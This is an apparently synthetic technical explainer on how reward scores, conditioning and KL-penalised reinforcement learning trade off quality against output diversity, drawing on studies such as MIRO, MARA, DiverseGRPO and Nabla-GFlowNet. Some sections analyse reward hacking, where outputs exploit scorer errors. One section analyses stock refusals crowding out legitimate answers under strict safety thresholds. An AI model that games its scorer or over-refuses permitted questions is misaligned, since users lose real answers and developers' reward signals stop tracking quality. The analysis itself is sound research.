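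- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

A second theorem gives the opposite result for errors with very light tails. If V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t+1)/P(X > t) approaches zero, then the average true value grows without limit.

The table shows the average true value when V is drawn from N(0, 1), for three kinds of error. The power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/(1+x)³. The errors have different means, so values are best compared within a column rather than across columns.

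| Measured score at least | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.89 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 10.05 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

With the power-law error, about 9.5% of outputs score at least 2 and about 1.1% score at least 4. A user who asks for the top 1% therefore gets worse outputs than one who asks for the top 10%. The exponential error is light-tailed but doesn't meet the second theorem's condition, and the true value stops rising at 1.

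The selected outputs can be as varied as the base distribution if the large errors occur in many unrelated outputs. But if most of the large errors come from one trick, such as the captions printed inside images that Khanuja and colleagues found, nearly every selected output will use that trick.

### Dependent errors and bounded scores

Both theorems require the error to be independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is rarely the case in practice. They give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value, yet a high threshold still fails. The true value V follows N(0, 1), and the scorer is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where its error has a variance of 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that range with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average true value as the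 threshold rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because outputs near the top of that range need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. In either case, a stricter threshold can't raise the average true value beyond the limit.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The other, a smaller model, did the same for random token sequences, but Starling's results on random sequences were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found only small gains, on texts that the chat model would almost never write. This suggests that the two models' errors are light-tailed, but light tails alone don't protect against dependent errors. The researchers suspect dependence because earlier research found that optimising against a reward model eventually made outputs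 worse.

A bounded score prevents extreme values from dominating an exponential tilt. But squeezing the scores between 0 and 1 without changing their order doesn't change a percentile cut, because the same outputs stay in the top 1%. Sorting the scores into equally filled bins doesn't change it either if the top bin holds the same outputs. Clipping helps because all outputs above the cap tie, so the user can't ask for the most extreme ones. However, clipping is a disadvantage when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge gains and losses.

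### An image model conditioned on one score or seven

MIRO shows how a scorer that misses part of what is wanted affects a trained model. Dufour and colleagues trained image models with 0.36 billion parameters on 16 million captioned images. They rated the images with seven scorers, one for aesthetics, three for human preference, two for the match between image and caption, and one for scientific accuracy. For each score, they turned the image's bin number into an embedding and added it to the caption's tokens. They also trained a baseline without scores and seven models with one score each.

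GenEval tests whether an image contains the objects, colours, counts and positions that the prompt specifies. The aesthetic score and ImageReward, one of the preference scorers, are measured on a separate set of prompts.

| Model | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 5.18 | 0.52 | 52 |
| Aesthetics only | 6.65 | 0.00 | 33 |
| ImageReward only | 5.31 | 1.04 | 57 |
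| Scientific accuracy only | 4.62 | 0.56 | 58 |
| All seven scores | 6.28 | 1.06 | 57 |
| All except aesthetics | 5.05 | 1.03 | 63 |
| No score, half synthetic captions | 4.96 | 0.52 | 57 |
| All seven, half synthetic captions | 6.28 | 1.11 | 68 |
| The same model, aesthetic target of 0.625 | 5.24 | 1.18 | 75 |

The model conditioned only on aesthetics got the highest aesthetic scores from its own scorer, but its images often didn't show what the prompt asked for. Even on prompts for a single object, its GenEval score was 74, compared with the baseline's 94. The model conditioned on all seven scores kept most of the aesthetic gain and followed prompts better than the baseline. Several single-score models followed prompts at least as well, so its advantage was doing well on both measures.

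An aesthetic condition needn't cause such a large loss, because the model still receives the caption. One possible cause is that the most attractive training images have less literal captions. Guidance may also contribute, because it compared high and low aesthetic scores for the same caption, which strengthens the aesthetic score's influence but not the caption's. The aesthetic model reached 6.65 at a guidance rate of 7.

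Dufour and colleagues drew 128 images per prompt from the seven-score model with synthetic captions and kept the one with the highest aesthetic score. This lowered GenEval from 68 to 63, whereas selecting by ImageReward raised it to 75. The model and its guidance were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the score used for selection.

Lowering the aesthetic target was as effective for GenEval as this selection by ImageReward and needed only one image per prompt. On a scale where 1 is the highest target, Dufour and colleagues reduced the aesthetic target to 0.625 and kept the other six targets at 1. GenEval rose from 68 to 75, but the aesthetic score fell from 6.28 to 5.24, most of the way back to the baseline. They chose 0.625 after comparing several targets on GenEval itself, so the 75 may be slightly optimistic.

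GenEval measures fidelity to the prompt, not variety. A model that drew the same correct picture every time it was given a prompt could get full marks. In their appendices, Dufour and colleagues test guidance rates, binning methods, removing each score and a shorter period of conditional training, but none of these experiments measures how much images for the same prompt differ. Their case for diversity rests on the theorem discussed earlier.

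### Toxicity scores that penalise dialects and groups

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic: fine-tuning it on non-toxic comments, two methods of steering it during generation, and returning the least toxic of ten outputs. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. Higher perplexity means the model has become less likely to produce such text.

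*Plug and Play Language Models*, one of the steering methods, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity is an average per token, so the difference in likelihood grows with length. A typical 20-token tweet would become about 3 million times less likely in the first case and about 5 trillion times less likely in the second.

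Stronger steering widened the gap between dialects. GeDi, the other steering method, combines the probabilities of two language models and has an adjustable strength, much like guidance. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on matching tweets in White-Aligned English. At the highest GeDi strength tested, it was almost 400 times as high.

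Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with the original GPT-2's. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations were worse for prompts in African-American English, most clearly in staying on topic. Training on forum comments and testing on tweets caused some of the general rise in perplexity, but it doesn't explain why perplexity rose so much more on harmless tweets in one dialect than on their equivalents in the other.

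Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the labelled comments that the detoxification methods rely on. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of these groups appear often in toxic text. A classifier can then reduce its training error by treating the dialect or a group's name as a sign of toxicity. Xu and colleagues expect models with control codes, such as CTRL, to have the same problem, though they didn't test one.

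Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, similarly found that detoxified versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters covered text about marginalised groups, and text in their dialects, less well. They removed training documents above a toxicity threshold, and the strictest threshold kept only 22% of the documents. For non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 44% to 17%, and to 1% when they also filtered the model's outputs.

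The remaining high toxicity scores also became less reliable after strong detoxification, and human raters often disagreed with them. We would expect this when toxic text becomes rare. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's texts are toxic, 83% of the flags are correct. If only 0.5% are toxic, 18% are correct, so further filtering removes mostly harmless text.

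Welbl and colleagues also point out that their toxicity score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A score of 0.7 means that the classifier is more certain than at 0.5, not that the text is worse. Conditioning on a score close to zero therefore restricts the model to text that the classifier is almost certain is not toxic, which may exclude harmless sentences about a minority. Korbak and colleagues in effect did this by setting a very strict toxicity threshold.

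Both 2021 papers tested older models and classifiers, so the gap may be larger or smaller today. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports the same mechanism in an experiment on simple artificial data. The experiment repeatedly trained models on their own outputs, after a verifier with a skewed reference sample had selected among them. When each round's selected outputs replaced the old data, a small cluster disappeared completely at sample sizes of 100 and 300 and almost completely at 500. When the old data stayed in the pool, the cluster still shrank. A loop like Quark's could therefore turn a moderate bias in the scorer into the loss of a whole kind of output, even if it keeps its old samples.

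### Refusals as cheap high scorers

In the earlier example, where a stock refusal filled the top safety bin, we assumed that the model refused half the time. But even rare refusals can dominate the output, because they contain nothing harmful, while real answers to a sensitive but legitimate question have to mention the subject and often score a little lower.

Suppose a chat model refuses a medical question 5% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of 950 different answers, all equally likely. The refusal always passes the safety check. The table shows what happens as the check becomes stricter for the answers.

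| Share of answers that pass | Different answers left | Share of refusals in the output | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 950 | 5% | 9.7 |
| 20% | 190 | 21% | 6.7 |
| 2% | 19 | 72% | 2.0 |

If the developer also required a real answer, the strictest check would leave 19 equally likely answers and 4.2 bits of entropy. Accepting refusals removes a further 2.2 bits, even though the model originally refused only one time in twenty. A user who asks repeatedly would mostly see the same refusal.

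The effect depends on how often the base model refuses. A model trained only on web text rarely refuses, so the condition has few refusals to amplify. A chat model that has learned to refuse is more susceptible to the effect, as is a conditional model whose safest training examples include many refusals. The calculation shows how a safety condition could narrow the answers, but measuring the effect in a real model requires counting refusals at each target score.

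Avoiding a topic has the same effect as refusing, and it can affect some groups more than others. Xu and colleagues mention Microsoft's Zo chatbot, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Measuring average toxicity wouldn't reveal this, since not discussing a religion isn't toxic.

Adding a helpfulness score is a natural remedy, because refusals score low on it. But a refusal may be the right answer to a dangerous request, so the developer should either set a lower helpfulness target for those prompts or use a helpfulness scorer that does not penalise justified refusals.

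### Raters who prefer typical text

Human ratings can have a similar bias. The 2025 paper that introduced Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method, proposed that people prefer familiar text and that models trained on their ratings become repetitive as a result. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the evidence that, when two responses are equally correct, annotators tend to favour the one with the higher probability under a base model. A reward model that predicts the ratings perfectly would learn this preference too, and collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

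To see how the preference affects variety, suppose the measured score is

$$s(y) = v(y) + \alpha \log p(y)$$

where v(y) is the true quality, p(y) the base probability and α the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Putting this score into the exponential tilt gives

$$p_\beta(y) \;\propto\; p(y)^{1+\alpha\beta}\, e^{\beta v(y)}$$

Without the bias, two equally good outputs keep their base odds, but the bias raises those odds to the power 1 + αβ. If αβ is 0.5 and the river and thief sentences from the earlier example are equally good, the odds between them rise from 80 to about 716. A cut-off has the same bias, because a rare sentence needs a higher true quality than a common one to pass.

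This mechanism doesn't require reinforcement learning. If a developer labels training texts with a preference score that is biased towards typical text, too much of that text will get the top label, and a model conditioned on that label will reproduce the imbalance.

There is evidence that raters favour probable text, but it doesn't show how much of the repetition in chat models comes from this preference. Raters may reasonably choose the more probable of two equally correct answers because it is clearer. To separate a preference for probable text from a preference for clarity, researchers would have to compare answers that match in correctness, clarity, length and tone.

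The repetition may also have other causes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity but preference training reduced it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark had answers with only one meaning. This loss could come from biased raters or from the training method. The same paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a common story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Those stories did not necessarily reflect anyone's preference.

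Training on human-made examples does not always lead to collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that, depending on the model and dataset, a model's outputs can be more varied than the text it should imitate. Supervised fine-tuning can move diversity towards the target whether it starts too low or too high.

Verbalized Sampling leaves the model and the scorer unchanged. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for several answers in one response, for example five jokes about coffee, each with a probability. The program then draws one of the five according to these probabilities. Asking for the answers together fits the NoveltyBench finding that models give more varied answers when they can see their earlier ones. But the stated probabilities are generated text and may not match how often the model would give each joke.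 If a biased scorer picks the best of the five, the preference for typical text returns.

### Adding scores

A second scorer helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose k scorers each report the true value plus an error with variance 1, and the errors of any two scorers have a correlation of ρ. The average of the k scores then has an error variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

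In an example where true values follow N(0, 1), the expected true value is half the requested score with one scorer and 88% of it with seven scorers whose errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, seven scorers reach only 64%, and adding more cannot raise this above 67%. Requesting the same score from all seven has the same result as requesting it for their average, because the scorers in this example are equally reliable.

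Combining several scores does not correct a bias they all share. If three preference models all learned from raters who favour typical text, each will give an unusual metaphor a low score, so requiring a high score from all three excludes the metaphor just as requiring a high score from one would. The same problem arises with several toxicity classifiers trained on the same labelled comments.

Dufour and colleagues give a formula for the effective number of independent scores, based on the correlations between them. For seven scores with equal variances and pairwise correlations of 0.5, it gives 2.8. They infer from MIRO's good results that its seven scores are diverse enough. But scores can be correlated because they all reflect real quality or because they share the same error, and the formula doesn't distinguish these cases. A developer can determine which is true only by checking the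 scores against something else, such as people's judgements of outputs that all the scorers rate highly.

Adding a score can also make the model worse. Removing the aesthetic score from MIRO raised GenEval from 57 to 63, so the other six scores had not fully corrected for what the aesthetic score misses. A developer should therefore test the model with each score left out in turn, as Dufour and colleagues did, and measure variety in the same tests.

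### Setting a threshold and checking who passes it

A moderate threshold reduces the influence of errors and keeps more outputs. In the example with power-law error, a threshold of 2 gave a higher average true value than a threshold of 4. Also excluding outputs that scored above 4 raised the average slightly, from 1.28 to 1.34, because it removed the outputs with the largest errors. In the refusal example, passing 20% of the real answers instead of 2% raised the entropy from 2.0 to 6.7 bits.

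A developer can set the threshold by having people rate samples from several score ranges and finding the score above which their ratings stop improving. For toxicity, this would be the score below which people see no further reduction in harm. A stricter threshold would remove variety without making the outputs safer. If the scorer's errors depend on the topic, this point may differ between topics, so a single threshold can be too strict for some and too lax for others.

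An audit should therefore measure the pass rate separately for each topic, dialect and group. The developer draws outputs from the base model, has people mark the acceptable ones, and calculates the share of those that pass the threshold. In the example at the start of this section, the pass rate was 90% for harmless answers that didn't mention the minority and 30% for those that did. The overall pass rate was 84%, so an audit that measured only that would have missed the low rate for answers that mentioned the minority.

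Evaluating outputs about small groups requires large samples or deliberate oversampling. If 1% of outputs concern a group, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no outputs about that group, even when the model is working correctly. With 500 outputs, the chance is 0.7%, but the expected five examples are still too few to estimate a pass rate.

The choice of groups also needs care, since an audit can't detect a loss in a category that nobody counts. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that diversity measures should reflect what matters to particular stakeholders, because no single definition suits everyone. For a toxicity score, the auditors should include speakers of the dialects concerned, because auditors who misread African-American English in the same way as the original annotators will confirm the classifier's errors.

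When an audit finds a gap, the developer can relabel the affected examples and retrain the scorer. It is quicker to set a separate threshold for each topic or dialect so that acceptable outputs pass at similar rates. This restores coverage but may let through more harmful text, because the scorer is still poor at telling harmful from harmless text in the affected category. Separate thresholds also require a reliable way to recognise each topic or dialect, and tools that identify dialects can make mistakes.

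## Conditioning compared with optimising for the score

Some AI safety researchers argue that conditioning keeps variety that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) removes. RLHF treats writing as a series of choices and reinforces those that lead to highly rated text. If one answer scores slightly better than another, training pushes the model towards always giving the better one. Conditional training rewards only accurate prediction, so a model that has seen ten kinds of highly rated answer should produce all ten in their original proportions, which helps a user who wants several continuations to choose from. The user can also leave less room for outputs that exploit raters' mistakes by requesting a score that people often reach rather than the highest possible one.

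Supporters of this argument concede that conditioning has drawbacks. Learning the whole distribution at every score is harder than learning one good way of answering, so conditional models often perform worse. Requesting an extreme score still selects outputs that fool the raters. Variety may also matter less for an agent that acts in the world than for a program that suggests text.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

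The argument is correct for optimisation without a restraint, where the best policy always gives the highest-scoring output. But RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, and the optimum is then the exponential tilt, as shown earlier. If the penalty has weight λ (so that β = 1/λ), the odds of two outputs at the optimum are

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s(y_1)-s(y_2)}{\lambda}\right)$$

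A score gap of 0.1 multiplies the base odds by 2.7 if the weight λ is 0.1 and by about 22,000 if λ is 0.01. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value, which makes the factor about 10⁴³. λ has meaning only relative to the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten.

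*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because at the same optimum every output that the base model can produce keeps a probability above zero. That conclusion holds if collapse means that an output becomes impossible, but a user who draws ten answers will practically never see one that is 22,000 times less likely than another.

In the six-output example, the tilt with λ = 0.1 has a higher mean score and higher entropy than the cut at 0.8. With λ = 0.01, more than 99.99% of the tilt's samples are F, while the cut still leaves four outputs. Conditioning therefore keeps more variety than optimising for the score when the requested score is moderate and the penalty is weak.

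### When the objective itself specifies collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) call a distribution multimodal if it gives every high-scoring output a high probability. They show that the optimum of the KL-penalised objective is often not multimodal, even with unlimited computation and perfect training. This happens in two situations.

In the first case, the penalty is weak and good outputs have slightly different scores, so the exponential turns small score gaps into enormous odds. In the second case, good outputs have equal scores but very different base probabilities. The exponential factor is 1 whatever the value of λ, so the river sentence stays eighty times as likely as the thief sentence.

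Requesting a range of scores would avoid the narrowing added in the first situation. It would not do so in the second, where the narrowness comes from the base model and conditioning preserves exactly the same odds. The paper's title is therefore too strong if it suggests that the objective causes both kinds of collapse.

When both the scores and the base probabilities differ, the penalty weight λ determines which output is more likely. In one of the paper's examples, a common output scores 0.75 and an output about 6.7 times rarer scores 1.0. At the optimum, the two are equally likely when λ is 0.132. The common output is 1.3 times as likely as the rare one when λ is 0.15, but the rare one is 1.8 times as likely as the common one at 0.10 and about ten billion times as likely at 0.01. With many outputs, no single λ can make every pair equally likely.

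Reversing the KL divergence doesn't solve this. Many researchers expect a penalty on KL(p‖π), the forward divergence, to preserve more kinds of output. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\lambda\,p(y)}{\Lambda - s(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant above the highest score that makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal scores again keep their base odds. In the six-output example, we can choose λ so that this optimum has the same mean score, 0.894, as the tilt with β = 10. F then has a probability of 65%, compared with 44% under the tilt, and the entropy is 1.75 bits instead of 2.04. The forward penalty also leaves more of the worst outputs, with A or B appearing in 13.6% of samples instead of 3.6%.

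### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that all good outputs are equally likely at the optimum. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), has three steps:

- Draw a batch of outputs and mark those that score at least τ as good.
- Choose the good output with the highest base probability as the anchor, z.
- Leave the rewards of the other outputs below τ unchanged, and give every good output y the reward s(z) + λ[log p(z) − log p(y)].

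The added term exactly cancels the base model's preference for the anchor. For the equally scored river and thief sentences, the term is λ log 80, or only 0.044 when λ is 0.01.

If we apply MARA to the six outputs with τ = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, the anchor is C or D, and E and F both get a reward of 0.91. C, D, E and F then each have a probability of 0.238. The entropy rises from 2.04 bits without MARA to 2.23 bits, but the mean score falls from 0.894 to 0.857. MARA treats all outputs above the threshold as equally good, so F loses the advantage of its higher score.

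This also makes errors near the threshold more harmful. Suppose the scorer wrongly gives 0.8 to a worthless output with a base probability of one in a million. The ordinary optimum would leave it at about one in a million, but MARA's would raise it to 19%, the same as each good output. Training might never sample this particular output, but a long text has many such wordings. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual good outputs rather than of the ideas they express, so if there are a hundred good ways to write the river metaphor and ten to write the thief metaphor, the river still appears ten times as often.

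### Collapse that training adds

A trained model can be narrower than the optimum of its objective. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, another with 0.1 and a wrong answer with 0.5. Both correct answers earn a reward of 1. The model has one adjustable number, or logit, per answer, and training follows the gradient of the average reward. The common answer's logit at first rises four times as fast as the rare one's, because the gradient is proportional to each answer's current probability. When the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%, the odds between the correct answers have grown from 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1. A KL penalty would eventually bring the odds back to 4 to 1, but training may stop long before that.

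A likely example comes from GX-Chen and colleagues, who trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model was more likely to write. Runs that settled on 2 can't have reached the optimum, because when two answers earn the same reward, the optimum never gives more probability to the one that was less likely under the base model. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

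*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in image models. During training, the model learns only from images it currently generates, so once it stops generating a certain kind of image, neither the reward nor the KL penalty gives a signal that would bring that kind back.

The usual training algorithm can also exaggerate small score gaps. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. A group of two images with rewards of 0.90 and 0.91 gets values of −1 and 1, the same as if the rewards had been 0.5 and 0.9. As a model improves and its outputs score more alike, the updates can continue to depend on smaller and smaller differences.

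Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, model what happens as training continues without a penalty. If w_k is the share of outputs of kind k and r̄_k is their average reward, the shares change according to

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(r̄_k - \sum_j w_j r̄_j\Big)$$

Kinds with above-average rewards grow until only the best one remains. This equation has the solution w_k(t) ∝ w_k(0)e^(r̄_k t), an exponential tilt whose strength is the training time t. Stopping early therefore acts like a KL penalty with weight 1/t. A reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by only 2.7 at t = 100, but by about 22,000 at t = 1,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that the log-odds change linearly under idealised learning, and it attributes collapse to the expected-reward objective rather than to poor exploration.

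A developer can separate the two causes by sampling from the original model, weighting each sample by e^(s/λ) and comparing the result with the trained model's outputs. If the trained model's outputs are less diverse than the weighted samples, training has added to the loss of diversity. The test is practical only with a fairly strong penalty, because with a weak one a few samples carry nearly all the weight.

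### Losses in language models

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real user prompts. The table gives the reward from the model used in training, the reward from a separate model on test prompts, the average number of functionally different answers, and an embedding-based diversity measure. They built MARA on RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training | Training reward | Test reward | Different answers | Embedding diversity |
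|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

GRPO and RLOO raised the rewards considerably. They did not clearly reduce the number of different answers, given a standard error of about 0.25 on those counts, but embedding diversity fell by about an eighth. The starting model was a chat model that had probably gone through similar training, so it may already have produced less varied outputs. The TruthfulQA result mentioned earlier shows that preference training can cause a much larger loss of diversity.

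MARA's benefit is also uncertain. The forward version gave the most different answers, but the usual version was within the margin of error of GRPO and RLOO and had the lowest embedding diversity. In a drug-design test, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules than a standard method (an average of 6,834 compared with 6,569) but fewer structurally distinct groups (59 compared with 67). This fits the concern that MARA spreads probability over individual outputs without adding new kinds of output.

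Models trained on problems with checkable answers often lose variety in another way. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) points out that after this training they tend to solve more problems on the first attempt but fewer when they get many attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems. With 16 independent attempts per problem, it solves 97% of them on average. If training makes it solve six of the problems every time and the other four never, its first-attempt accuracy rises to 60%, but it still solves only 60% with 16 attempts.

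### Losses in image models

Image models show larger losses. Liu and colleagues tested their training method, DRIFT, against others on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table gives their results for PickScore, which predicts human preference, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. DreamSim measures how different images look, using a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. Liu and colleagues compared the trained models' diversity at equal reward and their reward at equal diversity, so the figures in one row may come from different stages of training.

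| Method | SD 1.5: reward | DreamSim | Vendi | SD 3.5: reward | DreamSim | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.56 | 0.42 | 44.2 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 38.9 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.65 | 0.45 | 41.4 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 42.6 |
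| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 |

Ordinary GRPO cut the Vendi score by about half on both models, and adding a KL penalty recovered only a small part of the drop. Even DRIFT, which rewards diversity, cut the score by about 40%. DRIFT uses DreamSim during training, so its DreamSim results may overstate its diversity.

### Direct comparisons of the two approaches

Quark comes closest to a direct comparison. Lu and colleagues also ran their toxicity test with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO's average worst-case toxicity was 0.218, compared with 0.196 for Quark, and the two methods had the same distinct-2 and distinct-3. Conditioning therefore gave slightly lower toxicity but no more variety on these measures. However, Quark repeatedly samples and retrains, which makes it more like optimisation than training once on a fixed dataset would be.

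Korbak and colleagues' comparison with reward-weighted losses is weaker evidence, because those losses hardly improved the scores. No study appears to have compared an ordinary conditional model with an RLHF model at the same score by counting the different ideas in their answers to each prompt, so the claim that conditioning preserves more variety rests mainly on theory.

### Sampling in proportion to the reward

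Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of always seeking the highest reward. They assign a quantity called flow to every unfinished output. Suppose "Time is a" can continue only with "river", which earns a reward of 3, or "thief", which earns 1. The flow at "Time is a" is 3 + 1 = 4, so the model should choose "river" three times in four.

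An image can arise from many noisy images, so the calculation also needs the probability of going backwards. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, start from the condition

$$P_F(x_{t+1}\mid x_t)\,F(x_t) = P_B(x_t\mid x_{t+1})\,F(x_{t+1})$$

Here x_{t+1} is slightly less noisy than x_t, F is the flow, P_F is the model's denoising step and P_B is the fixed process that adds noise. Training reduces the mismatch between the two sides at every step. If they match everywhere and the flow of each finished image equals its reward, the model samples each image with probability proportional to its reward.

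Their method, Nabla-GFlowNet, makes two changes. It takes the gradient of both sides with respect to the image, so that training can use information about which changes to the picture would raise the reward. It then subtracts the same equation for the original model, which cancels the noising term and keeps the new model close to the old one. The resulting target is

$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\,R(x)^{\beta}$$

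With log R as the score, this is again the exponential tilt. The method therefore has the same optimum as KL-penalised reinforcement learning, and any advantage at the same strength must come from training that gets closer to that optimum. The table gives results after up to 200 updates on Stable Diffusion 1.5. ReFL and DRaFT-LV follow the reward's gradient directly, without a KL penalty. HPSv2 is another predictor of human preference.

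| Method | Aesthetic reward | DreamSim diversity | HPSv2 reward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.83 | 35.9 | 0.238 | 37.8 |
| ReFL | 9.53 | 8.2 | 0.367 | 19.8 |
| DRaFT-LV | 10.21 | 6.4 | 0.375 | 21.1 |
| GFlowNet without reward gradients | 7.20 | 19.4 | 0.255 | 32.5 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 7.90 | 29.7 | 0.353 | 24.4 |

On the aesthetic reward, Nabla-GFlowNet kept 83% of the original diversity, but it gained less than half as much reward as DRaFT-LV. It beat the GFlowNet without reward gradients on both reward and diversity, although both have the same form of target, which suggests that the training method matters. On HPSv2, where its reward was close to DRaFT-LV's, its advantage in diversity was much smaller. In the DRIFT experiments, it did about as well as GRPO with a KL penalty, as we would expect from methods with the same kind of optimum.

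*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reaches a different target by dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome. If training treats this division as a fixed weight during each update, rare outcomes get larger updates, which makes up for how seldom they appear. The final probabilities are proportional to the rewards and don't depend on the base model. In the six-output example, they range from 0.11 for A to 0.22 for F, with an entropy of 2.54 bits and a mean score of 0.80. The paper adds a KL penalty for cases where the base model's probabilities should still matter. They usually should for text, because otherwise fluent and clumsy versions of an answer would be equally likely whenever they got the same score.

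### Rewarding diversity behind a quality gate

A developer can instead add a bonus for outputs that differ from others for the same prompt. DiverseGRPO uses DreamSim to compare all images for one prompt and sorts them into clusters. Each image gets a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of its cluster. With 16 images in clusters of 12, 3 and 1, the bonuses are 1.15, 2.31 and 4. The method multiplies each bonus by 0.7 and adds the result to the image's quality score.

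The bonus shrinks as a cluster grows, so it can stop the best kind of image from taking over. Suppose there are two kinds, and one has a quality score 0.5 higher. In the growth equation above, the lower-scoring kind would disappear without the bonus. With the bonus, the two kinds have equal total rewards when the lower-scoring kind makes up about 28% of the images.

DiverseGRPO also keeps the model close to the original during the first four denoising steps and leaves it free afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of denoising accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity, but the usual KL penalty is weakest there because its formula divides by the amount of noise, which is large at that stage. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the two changes raised DreamSim diversity from 0.128 to 0.152, with PickScore almost unchanged at 0.881 and 0.884. Liu and colleagues omitted the KL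 penalty from the baseline because it slowed the improvement in quality. They also give no diversity figure for the original model in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of its variety survived.

A bonus without a gate can reward failures. A broken image usually looks unlike the others, so it may form its own cluster and earn the largest bonus. A quality gate prevents this:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} s(y) & \text{if } s(y)<\tau \\ s(y)+\eta\,\min(d(y),c) & \text{if } s(y)\ge\tau \end{cases}$$

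The developer scores each output, measures its difference d(y) from the rest of the group, and adds a bonus for that difference only if the score reaches τ. The weight η sets how much the difference counts, and the cap c limits the reward for extreme outliers. With a safety score, the threshold τ ensures that harmful outputs get no bonus for being unusual.

DRIFT uses a cap but not a gate. It also normalises the quality reward and the diversity bonus separately, so that a change in the scale of one doesn't outweigh the other. To support the bonus, DRIFT generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a group with similar rewards, leaving out images with extreme ones. It also supports the bonus by adding noise to the encoded prompt during training, which improved diversity by 3% to 15% at matched reward. Adding the noise only at generation time had no noticeable effect.

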